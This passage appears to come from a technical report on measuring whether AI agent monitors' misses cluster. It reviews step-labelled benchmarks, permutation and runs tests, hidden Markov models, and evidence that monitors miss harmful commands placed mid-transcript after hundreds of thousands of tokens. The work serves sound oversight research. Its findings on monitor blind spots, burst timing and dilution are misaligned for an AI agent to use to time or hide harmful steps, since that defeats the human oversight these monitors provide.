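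Other datasets mark when trouble begins, because they are meant to test whether a monitor intervenes in time. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, built 9,429 trajectories of coding agents and labelled the step at which each rogue agent departs from its task. They record only the monitor's first flag. They also average over three runs and report little variation, but a stable average doesn't show whether the monitor missed the same trajectories each time. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *PASTABench*, mark two points in each of 1,139 trajectories: the earliest sign of danger and the point at which continuing would cause irreversible harm. Their test ends when the monitor first interrupts. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels only the first hazardous step.

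Having a target for every step is not always enough to show clustering. Gu and colleagues derive their targets from three landmarks in each harmful trajectory, so a harmless step between two harmful ones can get the target "stop", just as they do. *StepGuard* labels each action separately but builds every unsafe trajectory around one designated unsafe action.

Three datasets come closer to what a test for clustering needs. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) labels each tool call in complete trajectories as safe, controversial or unsafe. Its evaluation data contain 7,188 calls, of which 1,633 are unsafe and 1,781 controversial, so counting controversial calls as harmful more than doubles the number of harmful calls. Counted that way, GPT-4o missed 4% of harmful calls in one source collection, 40% in another and none in the third. These differences would produce a correlation of about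 0.13 between misses on calls from the same collection even if misses within each collection were independent. The paper pools its results over all calls instead of reporting them by trajectory. Each sample includes the history before the call, so someone with the verdicts could probably regroup them by trajectory, which would be an easy first measurement of clustering.

*AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) labels all 71,024 steps of 12,536 synthetic trajectories. In 5,536 of these, instructions planted in something the agent reads take over its behaviour. The hijacked trajectories contain 2.2 harmful steps on average and at most eight. In more than half of them, every step after the planted instruction is harmful, so the harmful steps are consecutive and come last. On these trajectories, a monitor that gets worse towards the end would be hard to distinguish from one whose misses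 come in bursts.

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has longer trajectories, with 24 steps on average. It covers harm that agents cause through their own errors, without an attacker. The 430 risky trajectories contain 978 labelled steps, and monitors have to identify which steps are risky. However, the scoring accepts an answer within three steps of the right one, which makes the order of hits and misses unclear when risky steps are close together.

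| Test set | Harmful steps labelled | Verdicts in the published results |
|---|---|---|
| *AutoMonitor-Bench* | None located | One per sample |
| *ATBench* | None located | One per trajectory |
| StepShield, Felicia and colleagues | Start of the violation | First flag only |
| PASTABench, Sun and colleagues | Two time markers | First interruption only |
| TS-Bench, Mou and colleagues | Every tool call | Pooled over calls |
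| AgentDrift, Pinjari and Saint-Germain | All, 2.2 per hijacked trajectory | One per trajectory |
| HINTBench, Wang, Hou and colleagues | All, 2.3 per risky trajectory | Averages over steps |

A limited search in late 2026 found no published series of step-level hits and misses from an agent monitor. One may exist in a paper the search didn't cover or in a company's internal records. Until one is found, claims about how strongly real monitors' misses cluster are inferences from average miss rates and from studies of agents' own errors.

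### Three ways to get suitable trajectories

A developer who plants harmful steps in real transcripts controls their number, kind and spacing. They can put the same harmful action early in one version of a transcript and late in another, or next to another harmful action in one version and twenty steps away from it in another. This control makes planting the best way to distinguish between bursts, shared blind spots and drift.

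Planted steps can share a flaw that gives them away. If one writer produces all the plants in a transcript and none affects later steps, a monitor may notice the artificial style and catch all of them, or fail to notice it and catch none. The test would then have created what looks like a shared blind spot. Wang, Hou and colleagues reduce this problem by altering one to three points in the outline of a safe trajectory and then rewriting the whole trajectory so that later steps fit the change. Synthetic data can also give the answer away through details unrelated to behaviour. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found that a lookup using only the user's name, company and contacts distinguished hijacked trajectories from the rest with 86% accuracy.

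Good results on planted failures may not carry over to natural ones. Dubey tested statistical monitors that detected many planted failures. On natural failures, they did no better than chance at ranking bad runs above good ones, and they caught one of three fabricated results. Three cases is a very small sample, and these monitors aren't language models, but the result is a reason to check any estimate from planted steps against real misbehaviour.

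Replaying a recorded incident, as OpenAI has done with some of its own, provides that check. The harmful steps keep their real context and spacing, and the developer can run the monitor on the recording many times. A replay can show that the monitor would have missed six steps in a row on a particular day, but not how often that happens, because developers can only replay incidents that somebody or some monitor noticed. An escape rate calculated from replays will probably be too low, since it leaves out the cases that everyone and every monitor missed. A recording may also end early because someone stopped the agent.

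Outside researchers can rarely use this method. Felicia and colleagues had observed rogue behaviour in companies' systems, but the logs were too confidential to publish and contained too few events for statistics, so they generated new trajectories from 127 incident patterns. These preserve the type of violation, but the order and spacing of the harmful steps come from the model that wrote the trajectories.

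Labelling natural misbehaviour by hand can, in principle, show everything a developer wants to know, including how many harmful steps real plans contain and how far apart they are. But natural misbehaviour is rare, and labelling it is slow. Dubey planned a study of naturally fabricated results that required ten hallucinations, but found two in 55 runs and only nine in all 175. According to Pinjari and Saint-Germain, the people who built one set of 184 failed runs spent about 85 hours, or 28 minutes per run, marking only the decisive error in each. If one ordinary trajectory in 1,000 were harmful, finding 50 harmful ones at that speed would take about 23,000 hours.

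AI labellers are faster than people, but their errors matter more when measuring misses in a row than when measuring average miss rates. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had a model find the key error in failed web tasks and compared its choices with human labels on 150 trajectories. The model's choice was within one step of the human label in 80% of cases. That is accurate enough to show roughly when a task went wrong, but a label that is off by one step can turn a hit into a miss followed by a false alarm. Agreement between AI judges doesn't guarantee correct labels either, since two of them have wrongly certified an entire benchmark.

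Human labellers have a different problem, hindsight. Someone who knows that a password search ended in theft may also mark earlier, innocent-looking steps as harmful. The monitor had no reason to flag those steps, but labelling them harmful creates a spurious run of misses just before the visible damage. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which labels ordinary errors step by step, sensibly counts a step as an error only if it was wrong on the evidence the agent had at that point. Labellers of harm could apply a similar rule by separately marking steps that look harmful only in hindsight.

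Given these limits, planted steps are the practical source for estimating correlations and burst lengths. A smaller set of replays and natural cases can then show whether those estimates are misleading.

### How many trajectories are enough

When misses within a trajectory are correlated, each additional verdict from the same trajectory adds less information. Suppose every trajectory has n harmful steps and any two outcomes in it have correlation ρ. The variance of the measured miss rate is then larger than it would be under independence by a factor called the design effect:

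design effect = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

In the design effect, the 1 is each verdict's own variance, and the other term comes from its correlation with the n − 1 other verdicts in the trajectory. With 20 harmful steps and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5. A test with 50 such trajectories yields 1,000 verdicts, but they carry only as much information about the miss rate as about 95 independent verdicts (1,000 / 10.5). For a measured miss rate of 26%, the 95% confidence interval is about 17% to 35%. Ignoring the correlation would give an interval of 23% to 29%.

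The same 1,000 verdicts are worth more when they come from more trajectories:

| Trajectories | Harmful steps in each | Design effect | Equivalent independent verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 |
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 |
| 20 | 50 | 25.5 | 39 |

Longer trajectories can't make up for having few of them. With 50 trajectories and a correlation of 0.5, the equivalent number of independent verdicts never exceeds 50 / 0.5 = 100, however many harmful steps each trajectory contains. Running the monitor again on the same 50 doesn't raise that limit if the cause of the correlation persists between runs. Bursts reduce the equivalent number less, because distant steps are nearly independent. Under the Gilbert–Elliott values used earlier, 20 consecutive harmful steps have a design effect of about 6.4, so the 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to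 about 157 independent ones.

If the miss rate were the only goal, the table would support using 500 trajectories with two harmful steps each. Trajectories that short can't show how long a burst lasts, so a better compromise is 200 trajectories with 20 harmful steps each. This yields 4,000 verdicts that carry about as much information as 380 independent ones, and it narrows the interval for the miss rate to roughly 22% to 30%. The extra trajectories also make rare outcomes more likely to appear. If 5.2% of ten-step plans escape, as in the beta-binomial example, a test with 50 such plans has a 7% chance of showing no escapes.

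Trajectories generated from the same template can be correlated. Wang, Hou and colleagues generated their 400 synthetic risky trajectories from 30 environments, about 13 from each. If the monitor's results on trajectories from the same environment had a correlation of only 0.1, the 400 would give about as much information as 180 independent trajectories. Error bars for such a set therefore have to treat environments, rather than trajectories, as the independent units.

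## Testing whether the misses come in runs

A monitor's sequence of hits and misses has the same form as a basketball player's shooting record, and much of the best statistical work on such sequences comes from a long dispute about basketball. Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky argued in 1985 that the "hot hand", the belief that a player who has just scored is more likely to score again, was an illusion. This was the consensus for about thirty years, until other researchers showed that the usual way of measuring streaks partly hides them. Pooling players of different skill, on the other hand, creates streaks that aren't there. A developer testing a monitor can easily make either mistake.

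### Three measurements on one row

Suppose a test trajectory contains 40 harmful steps, and the monitor misses 12 of them, or 30%. With a space between runs, the row is:

HHHHHHHHH MMMMM HHHHHHH MMMM HHHHHHHH MMM HHHH

The simplest measurement compares how often a miss follows another miss with how often it follows a hit. Nine of the 12 misses (75%) are directly followed by another miss, compared with three of the 27 hits that are followed by another outcome (11%). The difference of 64 percentage points also estimates the correlation between neighbouring outcomes, so ρ is about 0.64 here.

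If misses were independent, we would expect the share of misses after a miss to be 28% rather than 30%, because setting one miss aside leaves 11 misses for the other 39 places. The difference is small in a row of 40, but in a row of ten with three misses, the expected share is 2/9, or 22%. Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy*, proved that when misses are independent, this share is on average lower than the true miss rate in every row of finite length. Their smallest example is a fair coin flipped three times, where the average share of heads after a head is 5/12 instead of 1/2. The bias is larger after longer streaks. In rows of 100 with a 25% miss rate, the share of misses after three misses in a row averages only 16%. So a developer who calculates this share in each short trajectory and averages the results will underestimate clustering.

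The second measurement is the runs test of Wald and Wolfowitz (1940), in *On a Test Whether Two Samples are from the Same Population*. It uses the total number of runs, counting runs of hits as well as runs of misses. If every order of the same hits and misses is equally likely, then

expected runs = 1 + 2 × hits × misses / N = 1 + 2 × 28 × 12 / 40 = 17.8

variance = (expected runs − 1) × (expected runs − 2) / (N − 1) = 16.8 × 15.8 / 39 = 6.81

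The standard deviation is the square root of 6.81, or 2.61. The example row has 7 runs, so

z = (7 − 17.8) / 2.61 = −4.1.

The row has about four standard deviations fewer runs than independence predicts, which means clustering. Too many runs would mean that hits and misses alternate.

The z value relies on a normal approximation, which is rough for short rows. When there are fewer than 50 outcomes, the Python library statsmodels moves the count half a run towards the expected number, which changes z to −3.9. For a single row, you can also count the arrangements directly, as Penn State's *Test for Randomness* does for a sample of 16 values. Of the roughly 5.59 billion ways to place 12 misses among 40 steps, 263,380 have seven runs or fewer, so the probability of so few runs is about 1 in 21,000.

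The third measurement is the length of the runs. If misses are independent, a run continues with probability 0.3 after each miss. Run lengths then follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/0.7 = 1.43. About 70% of runs would be single misses, and only 9% would reach three. In the example, all three runs reach three, and their mean length is 4. This mean isn't separate evidence, because the counts it comes from, 12 misses and three runs, already went into the runs test.

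Run lengths can also show the shape of the distribution. If each outcome depended only on the one before it, run lengths would still be geometric, but with a longer mean. A mixture of many single misses and a few long runs would suggest that the monitor has a good state and a bad one. Gilbert looked at runs of correct digits, which correspond to a monitor's runs of hits, and plotted the share of runs that reach each length on a logarithmic scale. Independent errors give a straight line, whereas bursts give a curve that drops steeply because of the short runs inside bursts, then slopes gently because of the long runs between them. He had about 130 runs for each of his two telephone circuits. The example row has only four runs of hits, two of them cut off by the ends of the row, so it can't usefully show the shape.

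### Shuffling within trajectories

All three measurements go wrong when a developer joins many trajectories into one long sequence. Suppose half the trajectories are easy and half are hard, the monitor misses 10% of harmful steps in the easy ones and 50% in the hard ones, and misses within each trajectory are independent. In the pooled data, the monitor misses 43% of the steps that follow a miss and 24% of those that follow a hit. This difference arises only because a miss is more likely than a hit to come from a hard trajectory. With 20 trajectories of 20 harmful steps each, a runs test on the joined sequence would give a z of about −3.7 on average, even though no trajectory contains a burst.

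Wardrop (1995), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Hot Hand in Basketball*, argued that fans see a hot hand partly because they lump together shooters of different ability. Gilbert noted a similar problem with published data that combined hundreds of telephone circuits. The circuits differed so much that the combined curves didn't have the form his model predicts. Economists face the same problem with work histories. People who have been unemployed are more likely to be unemployed later, either because unemployment itself harms their prospects or because lasting traits, such as poor health, caused both spells. *Heterogeneity and State Dependence* (Heckman, 1981) covers how to separate those two explanations. For a monitor, the lasting trait is a shared blind spot or a hard trajectory.

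To test for bursts alone, compare each trajectory only with reshuffled versions of itself:

1. In every trajectory, count the pairs of neighbouring harmful steps that the monitor missed, and add up the counts.
2. Put the hits and misses of each trajectory in a random order, without moving any outcome to another trajectory, and count again.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Find the share of shuffles whose count is at least as high as the real one. This share is the p-value.

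Shuffling doesn't change the number of misses in each trajectory, so differences between trajectories can't produce a positive result. The shuffled rows also contain the small-sample bias that Miller and Sanjurjo found, so the comparison needs no correction for it. Tests of this kind are called permutation tests. Ritzwoller and Romano (2019) proved in *Uncertainty in the Hot Hand Fallacy* that a test must be a permutation test to have exactly the stated false-positive rate whatever the success rate.

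The two invented burst rows in the first table of patterns are short enough that we can count every rearrangement. Each row has ten harmful steps and five misses, and together they have three runs of misses. There are 252 × 252 = 63,504 ways to rearrange both rows, and 756 of them have three runs of misses or fewer, so p is 1.2%. In the shared blind spot pattern, one row is all M and the other is all H. Shuffling doesn't change either row, so this test can't detect a blind spot that covers a whole trajectory.

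Counting neighbouring pairs of misses usually gives a stronger test than counting longer runs, such as how often a fourth miss follows three, because few steps follow three identical outcomes. By Ritzwoller and Romano's formulas, at a 30% miss rate, comparing the miss rate after three misses with the rate after three hits has 8.4 times the variance of the same comparison after a single miss and a single hit. The single-outcome comparison also does better in their calculations when each outcome depends only on the previous one. To detect bursts that contain an occasional hit, a developer could reasonably count all pairs of misses within, say, five steps of each other, if they choose the distance before looking at the results.

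If the developer tests each trajectory separately, some may look bursty by chance. With ten trajectories and a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%. After correcting for this, Ritzwoller and Romano consistently found only one streaky player among the 26 in the 1985 experiment, a man who made 16 shots in a row just after missing 15 of 18. Miller and Sanjurjo had read the bias-corrected data as significant evidence of streaks. Both findings can be right, because one very streaky player can make the result for the whole group significant. Repeating a monitor analysis without the most extreme trajectory helps show whether the result comes from one strange transcript or a general tendency to miss in bursts, which need different fixes.

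### Removing a trend with position

The shuffle test relies on the assumption that, without bursts, every order of outcomes within a trajectory is equally likely. Drift in the miss rate breaks that assumption. Suppose the miss rate rises evenly from 10% at the first of 20 harmful steps to 50% at the last, and misses are otherwise independent. Then 200 such trajectories will contain about 392 pairs of neighbouring misses on average, but only about 339 after shuffling. The difference is about four standard deviations, so the test will indicate clustering even though no miss affects the next one.

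*The Hot Hand in Actual Game Situations* (2020) deals with the same difficulty in basketball, where shots in a real game differ in their chance of success. For a monitor, the developer can use all the trajectories to fit a single curve for the miss rate by position. A computer then draws each outcome at random, using the curve's miss rate for that position, and these simulated rows replace the shuffled ones. In the drift example, the simulated rows would contain about 392 pairs on average, and the false result would disappear.

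Keeping only the simulated rows that have the trajectory's real number of misses also removes the differences between trajectories. This works if each position multiplies the odds of a miss by the same factor in every trajectory. Fitting one curve to all trajectories is important because a flexible curve fitted to a single trajectory would follow its bursts, and the test would then remove the bursts it is meant to find.

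Consecutive steps in the row of harmful steps may also be far apart in the trajectory. The backup agent's second and third harmful steps were adjacent, but in other trajectories forty harmless steps could separate one harmful step from the next. The developer should therefore keep the original positions during the shuffle and report the results by the distance between harmful steps.

### Comparing totals between trajectories

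The shuffle can't detect a shared blind spot, so a second test has to compare the number of misses across trajectories. If every trajectory has n harmful steps and the monitor misses each one independently with probability m, the number of misses per trajectory has a variance of n × m × (1 − m). With 20 harmful steps and a miss rate of 30%, that variance is 4.2. In the mixture of easy and hard trajectories described above, it would be about 19.4.

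The standard test adds up (misses − 6)² / 4.2 over all trajectories, where 6 is the expected number of misses in each. With 20 trajectories, the sum should be about 19 if they all have the same miss rate, and the mixture gives about 92. A developer can instead pool all the outcomes, reassign them to trajectories at random and compare the spread of the totals with the original spread. Trajectories with different kinds of harmful steps will usually fail this test, so a failure shows that something differs between trajectories but doesn't identify it.

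Bursts also spread out the totals, because a trajectory with a long burst has many misses. The extra variance grows differently with length for bursts than for a shared blind spot. This table gives the design effect of each for blocks of consecutive harmful steps, using the earlier burst model with a 26% miss rate and a shared blind spot with a correlation of 0.5.

| Harmful steps in the block | Bursts | Shared blind spot |
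|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 5.5 |
| 20 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| 50 | 8.7 | 25.5 |
| 100 | 9.6 | 50.5 |

If misses come in bursts, the design effect levels off once the blocks are much longer than a bad stretch, whereas under a shared blind spot it keeps growing with block length. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld used the same idea to fit their model of lost internet packets. They matched how much the number of losses varied between windows of the same length, for lengths from one packet to 100,000, which would show a cause acting on any of those scales. Monitor data will rarely cover even the five rows of this table, but two or three block lengths are much more informative than one.

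If both tests are positive, the developer should check whether bursts alone could explain the spread of totals. The fitted model described below estimates how much spread bursts alone would produce. A clearly larger observed spread suggests a shared blind spot or differences in difficulty as well.

### Running the monitor again on the same step

Running the monitor twice on the same input shows how many of its misses are due to chance. At a 30% miss rate, the monitor will miss the same step in both runs 9% of the time if each miss is pure chance, and 30% of the time if it always misses the same steps. If the real figure is 25%, then

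(0.25 − 0.09) / (0.30 − 0.09) = 0.76,

so about three quarters of the variation comes from the steps themselves and one quarter from chance.

Comparing runs of the monitor on the same transcript also helps to locate the cause of a burst. An evaluator can calculate the correlation between the outcomes at one step and the next within a single run, then repeat the calculation with the first outcome from one run and the second from another. If the two correlations are about equal, the cause lies in the transcript, and if the second is near zero, it lies in the monitor's run.

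For some monitors, repeated runs on the same transcript are enough to estimate how often plans escape, without a model of bursts. Suppose the monitor judges each step in a separate call, can't see its earlier verdicts and makes its random choices afresh each time. Its verdicts on a fixed transcript are then independent, so any clustering comes from hard steps being close together. The chance that a plan escapes, meaning that the monitor misses all its harmful steps, is the product of the miss rates at those steps. If the monitor misses a plan's four harmful steps in 18, 20, 16 and 19 of 20 runs, the estimate is 0.90 × 1.00 × 0.80 × 0.95, or 68%. Averaging these estimates over all test plans gives an estimated escape rate for similar plans, but doesn't show how often such plans will occur in use.

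Running the monitor several times on the same transcript doesn't create extra trajectories. If a transcript has five monitor runs, the shuffle should apply the same random order to all five, or the test will count one difficult passage as five independent pieces of evidence. Repeated runs are useless if the developer has set the model to give the same answer every time.

### When the monitor's inputs overlap

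Many monitors read a window of recent steps, and consecutive windows share most of their text. A monitor that reads the last 20 steps rereads 19 of them at the next step. Suppose each step independently has a 1 in 50 chance of containing a remark that makes the monitor miss whatever else is in the window. If every step is harmful, a single remark then causes a run of at least 20 misses, and the average miss rate is 33%. The verdicts are dependent only because the windows overlap. Incremental monitoring can produce much longer runs because each input contains the whole record so far.

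These misses still let a harmful plan through, so they belong in the escape rate, but they aren't 20 separate observations of a monitor in a bad state. To check for this, the developer can halve the window and repeat the test. If the bursts become about half as long, the window probably sets their length. When the monitor gives one verdict for a whole chunk, the developer should shuffle chunks instead of steps.

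### Fitting the Gilbert–Elliott model

The tests so far can show that misses cluster, but estimating an escape rate for plans longer than those in the data requires a model. The roughest fit assumes that the monitor misses everything in the bad state and nothing in the good one. With L as the miss rate and B as the average length of a run of misses, the formulas in *Characterizing AI Service Traffic for 6G*, a 2026 study of network traffic from AI services, set the chance of leaving the bad state to r = 1/B and the chance of entering it to p = L × r / (1 − L). In the example row, L = 0.3 and B = 4, so r = 1/4 = 0.25 and p = 0.3 × 0.25 / 0.7 = 0.107. A plan of ten consecutive harmful steps then escapes with probability 0.3 × 0.75⁹, or 2.3%.

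The parameter p is easy to confuse with the miss rate. The same study found network software that used the configured loss rate as p, so a setting of 1% produced an expected loss rate of 2.78%. In the monitor example, setting p to 0.3 would give a miss rate of 55%.

A real monitor will probably catch some steps in the bad state and miss some in the good one. Gilbert's own method allows for catches in the bad state. It calculates the parameters from the miss rate, the chance of a miss after a miss, and the chance that a step between two misses is itself a miss. On a simulated sample of 500 digits, this gave him a negative probability because he had only ten cases from which to estimate the last quantity. The example row's three values are 30%, 75% and 100%, and the formulas also give it a negative probability, a −7% chance of a catch in the bad state. Haßlinger and Hohlfeld advise fitting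 a hidden Markov model to short records instead.

This is the general class to which the Gilbert–Elliott model belongs, with any number of hidden states instead of two. To fit the two-state version to a monitor:

1. Write out each trajectory with H or M at every harmful step and a blank at every harmless one. The state can change during a blank, so deleting the blanks would make bad stretches look too short.
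2. Choose starting values for the two chances of changing state and the two miss rates. The rough fit above is good enough, with the miss rates moved slightly away from 0 and 1.
3. Calculate how probable the observed rows are under these values.
4. Estimate how likely the monitor was to be in each state at each step, and use these estimates to improve the four values.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the probability of the data stops rising, and then start again from several other values.

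Step 3 uses the forward algorithm, which extends the bookkeeping with g and b from the calculation of the escape rate. After a miss, multiply by the miss rate of each state, as before. After a hit, multiply by the hit rate, and at a blank only let the state change. With the earlier burst values, a first outcome of H gives g = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and b = 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. If the next outcome is M, then

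g = (0.72 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.08) × 0.1 = 0.0707
b = (0.72 × 0.02 + 0.02 × 0.92) × 0.9 = 0.0295

and the probability of the row H M is their sum, 10.0%. To get the same result for 40 steps by listing every sequence of hidden states, one would need about 1.1 trillion sequences. In *Hidden Markov Models with Momentum* (2022), the cost of the forward algorithm grows only in proportion to the length of the row.

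In long rows, g and b become too small for a computer to store. *Computational issues in parameter estimation for hidden Markov models* (2023) recommends a scaled version for this reason. After each step, the program divides g and b by their sum and adds the logarithm of that sum to a running total. The final total is the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the data. For several trajectories, the program resets g and b at the start of each one and adds the totals together.

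Step 4 is the Baum–Welch algorithm, which *Temporal Parallelization of Inference in Hidden Markov Models* (2021) describes as a special case of expectation–maximization. It works through the row both forwards and backwards, so later outcomes also help to identify the state. Suppose it assigns a 90% chance of the bad state to one missed step and a 40% chance to a caught one. The first then counts as 0.9 of a miss in the bad state and the second as 0.4 of a hit. The new miss rate for the bad state is the sum of its fractional misses divided by the sum of its fractional misses and hits. The algorithm updates the chances of changing state in the same way, using fractional counts of changes.

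The fitted model also gives the probability that the monitor was in the bad state at each step. *Separating States in Astronomical Sources Using Hidden Markov Models* (2024) uses such probabilities to separate the flares of the star EV Lac from its quiet periods. The monitor's probabilities are only estimates, but a developer can use them to decide which parts of a transcript to read first when looking for the cause of the misses.

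To get error bars, the developer can draw whole trajectories at random with replacement, refit the model to each new sample and see how much the four values vary. Resampling single steps would destroy the order of the steps, which the model is meant to describe.

### Checking the model on trajectories held back

A model with two states will nearly always fit the data better than one with a single miss rate because it has more parameters, so the real test is how well it predicts data it wasn't fitted to. Before fitting, the developer sets aside some of the trajectories, perhaps a quarter, keeping all those from the same template or environment on the same side of the split. The fitted model then predicts the escape rate for the held-out trajectories, using the actual positions of their harmful steps.

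Suppose there are 50 such trajectories, each with ten consecutive harmful steps. If misses are independent and occur at a rate of 26%, the expected number of escapes is 0.00007, compared with 1.7 under the burst model and 2.6 under the shared blind spot model. A single escape would therefore be very strong evidence against independence, but it wouldn't help us choose between the other two models. Even if the burst model is right, there is an 18% chance of seeing no escapes.

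It therefore helps to check easier predictions too, such as the share of plans in which the monitor misses all of the first two, three or five harmful steps. If a fitted model predicts escapes accurately for short plans but predicts too few for long ones, the likely reasons are that bad stretches vary widely in length or that the model left out a shared blind spot. Lefter and McCall test related models in economics by checking whether past data can predict the model's errors, which it can't if the model is correct. For a monitor, the error is 1 for a miss or 0 for a hit, minus the miss probability that the model gave before the outcome was known. If these errors still correlate with earlier ones, the model hasn't captured all of the clustering.

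The developer can also compare the likelihood of the held-back rows under several models. Good models to compare are independence, drift alone, the beta-binomial model and the Gilbert–Elliott model. This is usually more sensitive than counting escapes because it uses every verdict. The developer should still report the predicted and actual escapes, because a model can describe the common short runs well and be wrong about the rare long ones.

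### When the data are too few

Detecting clustering takes far fewer data than measuring it. Ritzwoller and Romano give a formula for the number of outcomes needed. For an 80% chance of detecting clustering with a 5% rate of false positives, it comes to

(2.49 / (share of bursty trajectories × D))²,

where D is the difference between the miss rates after a miss and after a hit. They derived it for a success rate of 50%, but it is a fair guide at other rates. If every trajectory is bursty and D is 10 percentage points, about 620 verdicts are enough. If only one trajectory in five is bursty, the number rises to about 15,500. With a D of 48 points, as in the burst model, a few dozen would do.

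The example row shows that a clear positive result may reveal little about how strongly misses cluster or how many long plans would escape. Its p-value of 1 in 21,000 is strong evidence that the misses cluster in this trajectory, but the row contains only three points where a run of misses ended. A 95% interval for the chance that a run ends at the next step, based on 3 out of 12, goes from about 5.5% to 57%. With the rough model and a miss rate of 30%, the escape rate for ten consecutive harmful steps could then be anywhere from about 0.01% to 18%.

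The developer also can't distinguish a burst from a shared blind spot using one trajectory, because that requires comparing several. More trajectories don't help much if they are short. A bad stretch that averages 50 steps will usually cover all of a ten-step trajectory, so the monitor will look either consistently poor or consistently good within each one. The developer needs some trajectories in which bad stretches begin and end, and enough without such changes to recognise a lasting cause.

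Even with suitable trajectories, it takes many of them to distinguish the burst model from the shared blind spot by counting escapes. For five consecutive harmful steps, the two models' predictions are too close for any realistic test to distinguish. For ten steps, a test would need roughly 700 trajectories to have an 80% chance of distinguishing them, and for twenty, about 150. If the test data contain only short plans, the developer can report the escape rate for those lengths. For longer plans, they should give both models' predictions, because the data can't show which is more accurate.

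## Misses caused by long transcripts and by position

Language models tend to become less reliable as their input grows. *Context Rot* (Hong, Troynikov and Huber, 2025) found this even on deliberately simple tasks, such as copying a series of repeated words, and the decline was often uneven. This is a practical problem for monitoring coding agents, whose transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens. A token is the unit in which a language model reads text, about three quarters of an English word, so a monitor may have to find one harmful command in a transcript as long as several novels.

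If the monitor's miss rate depends on the length of the transcript and the step's position in it, harmful steps close together will have similar miss rates. Their misses will then cluster even if no miss causes another.

### Harmful actions after 800,000 harmless tokens

The most direct test is in *Classifier Context Rot* (May 2026). Martin and Roger asked three leading models of the time (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) whether a coding agent's transcript contained any harmful action. The instructions resembled those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact, and each model had to begin its answer with true or false.

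The study used two kinds of harm. For the obvious kind, the researchers took a clean Claude Code session and added a harmful command to one of the agent's ordinary commands. The harmful command either sent some of the user's data to an outside address or downloaded and ran a script. For the subtler kind, they took a harmful transcript from MonitorBench, a dataset in which an agent disables a firewall, and joined clean sessions to its start or to both ends.

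When 800,000 harmless tokens preceded the harmful transcript, the models missed the subtle harm 2 to 30 times as often as when they read the transcript alone. It is hard to infer the absolute rates from these factors. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so a model whose rate rose 30-fold must have missed at most 3.3% without the padding, but a doubling could be a rise from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. At the longest length, each of the three models also missed at least one obvious command.

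Detection was weakest when the subtle harm was in the middle of the transcript. With 500,000 harmless tokens before the harm and 100,000 after it, detection fell to 5% for a model answering without extended reasoning. Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning also got worse, but by much less. More reasoning usually helped, although GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget when all the harmless tokens came before the harm.

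Martin and Roger adjusted each model's instructions to keep false alarms on clean transcripts below 2%, but didn't measure the exact rate. Comparing one model across transcript lengths is therefore more reliable than comparing different models. True-or-false answers also don't show whether a model can no longer recognise the harm or is only less willing to flag anything, and the two problems need different fixes. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures describe the monitors of spring 2026.

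### Dilution and length

Adding harmless text makes a transcript longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) separated these two effects. They tested 15 safety classifiers, models trained to label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, on texts of 256 to 32,768 words.

In one set of texts, a short unsafe passage sat in neutral Wikipedia text, and average detection fell from 76% at the shortest length to 25% at the longest. In the other set, copies of the unsafe passage filled the whole text, so nothing diluted it, and detection fell only from 85% to 68%. Dilution therefore explains most of the loss in the first set, and length itself explains perhaps a third. Average accuracy on safe texts hardly changed, which suggests that these classifiers became worse at telling safe texts from unsafe ones.

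The researchers also measured how much weight six of the classifiers gave the unsafe passage when making a decision. That weight fell by a factor of three to five as the text grew. Hiding everything except the passage raised detection in long texts from 48% to 70%. Keeping the same amount of random filler instead lowered it to 24%, so the gain came from isolating the evidence rather than from shortening the input.

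Splitting the text into chunks of at most 512 words, and flagging it if any chunk looked unsafe, had a similar effect. On the longest texts, this raised a combined score for detection and precision from 40 to 79 out of 100. But across all lengths, it also raised the false alarm rate on safe texts from 17% to 29%.

Position also mattered. In prompts, detection was better at the ends than in the middle, and the gap widened from 7 percentage points at 256 words to 31 at 16,384. In responses, detection was best at the beginning and about as poor at the very end as in the middle. Chen and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely mainly on safety cues at the start of a reply. A developer therefore can't assume that a monitor will always detect evidence best at the end of a transcript.

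These classifiers are much smaller than the models that Martin and Roger tested, and they judge text instead of an agent's actions. But their detection also declined when the filler was source code, which is common in coding agents' transcripts. With that filler, average detection by six of the classifiers fell from 84% to 49%.

### How position could produce a burst

If an agent takes harmful steps 500,000 and 503,000 tokens into a 600,000-token transcript, both steps have about the same amount of text before and after them, and similar surroundings. If those things determine how likely the monitor is to notice a step, the two steps have almost the same miss rate. This is an inference, because Martin and Roger planted harm in one short stretch of each transcript and asked for a single verdict, so their data contain no sequence of hits and misses.

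An invented example shows how much it could matter. Divide a transcript into fifths, and let the miss rates in them be 10%, 25%, 60%, 25% and 10%. The average is again 26%, and given their positions, the misses are independent. The escape rate for a plan of ten harmful steps then depends on where the steps are:

| Position of the ten harmful steps | Escape rate |
|---|---|
| All in the middle fifth | 0.6% |
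| All in one fifth, chosen at random | 0.12% |
| Two in each fifth | 0.000014% |
| Every step at the average miss rate | 0.00014% |

A compact plan in a random place escapes about 860 times as often as we would expect from the average miss rate. Nearly all of those escapes come from plans that lie in the middle. If the miss rate there were 95%, as in Martin and Roger's worst case, and applied separately to each of the ten steps, 60% of those plans would escape.

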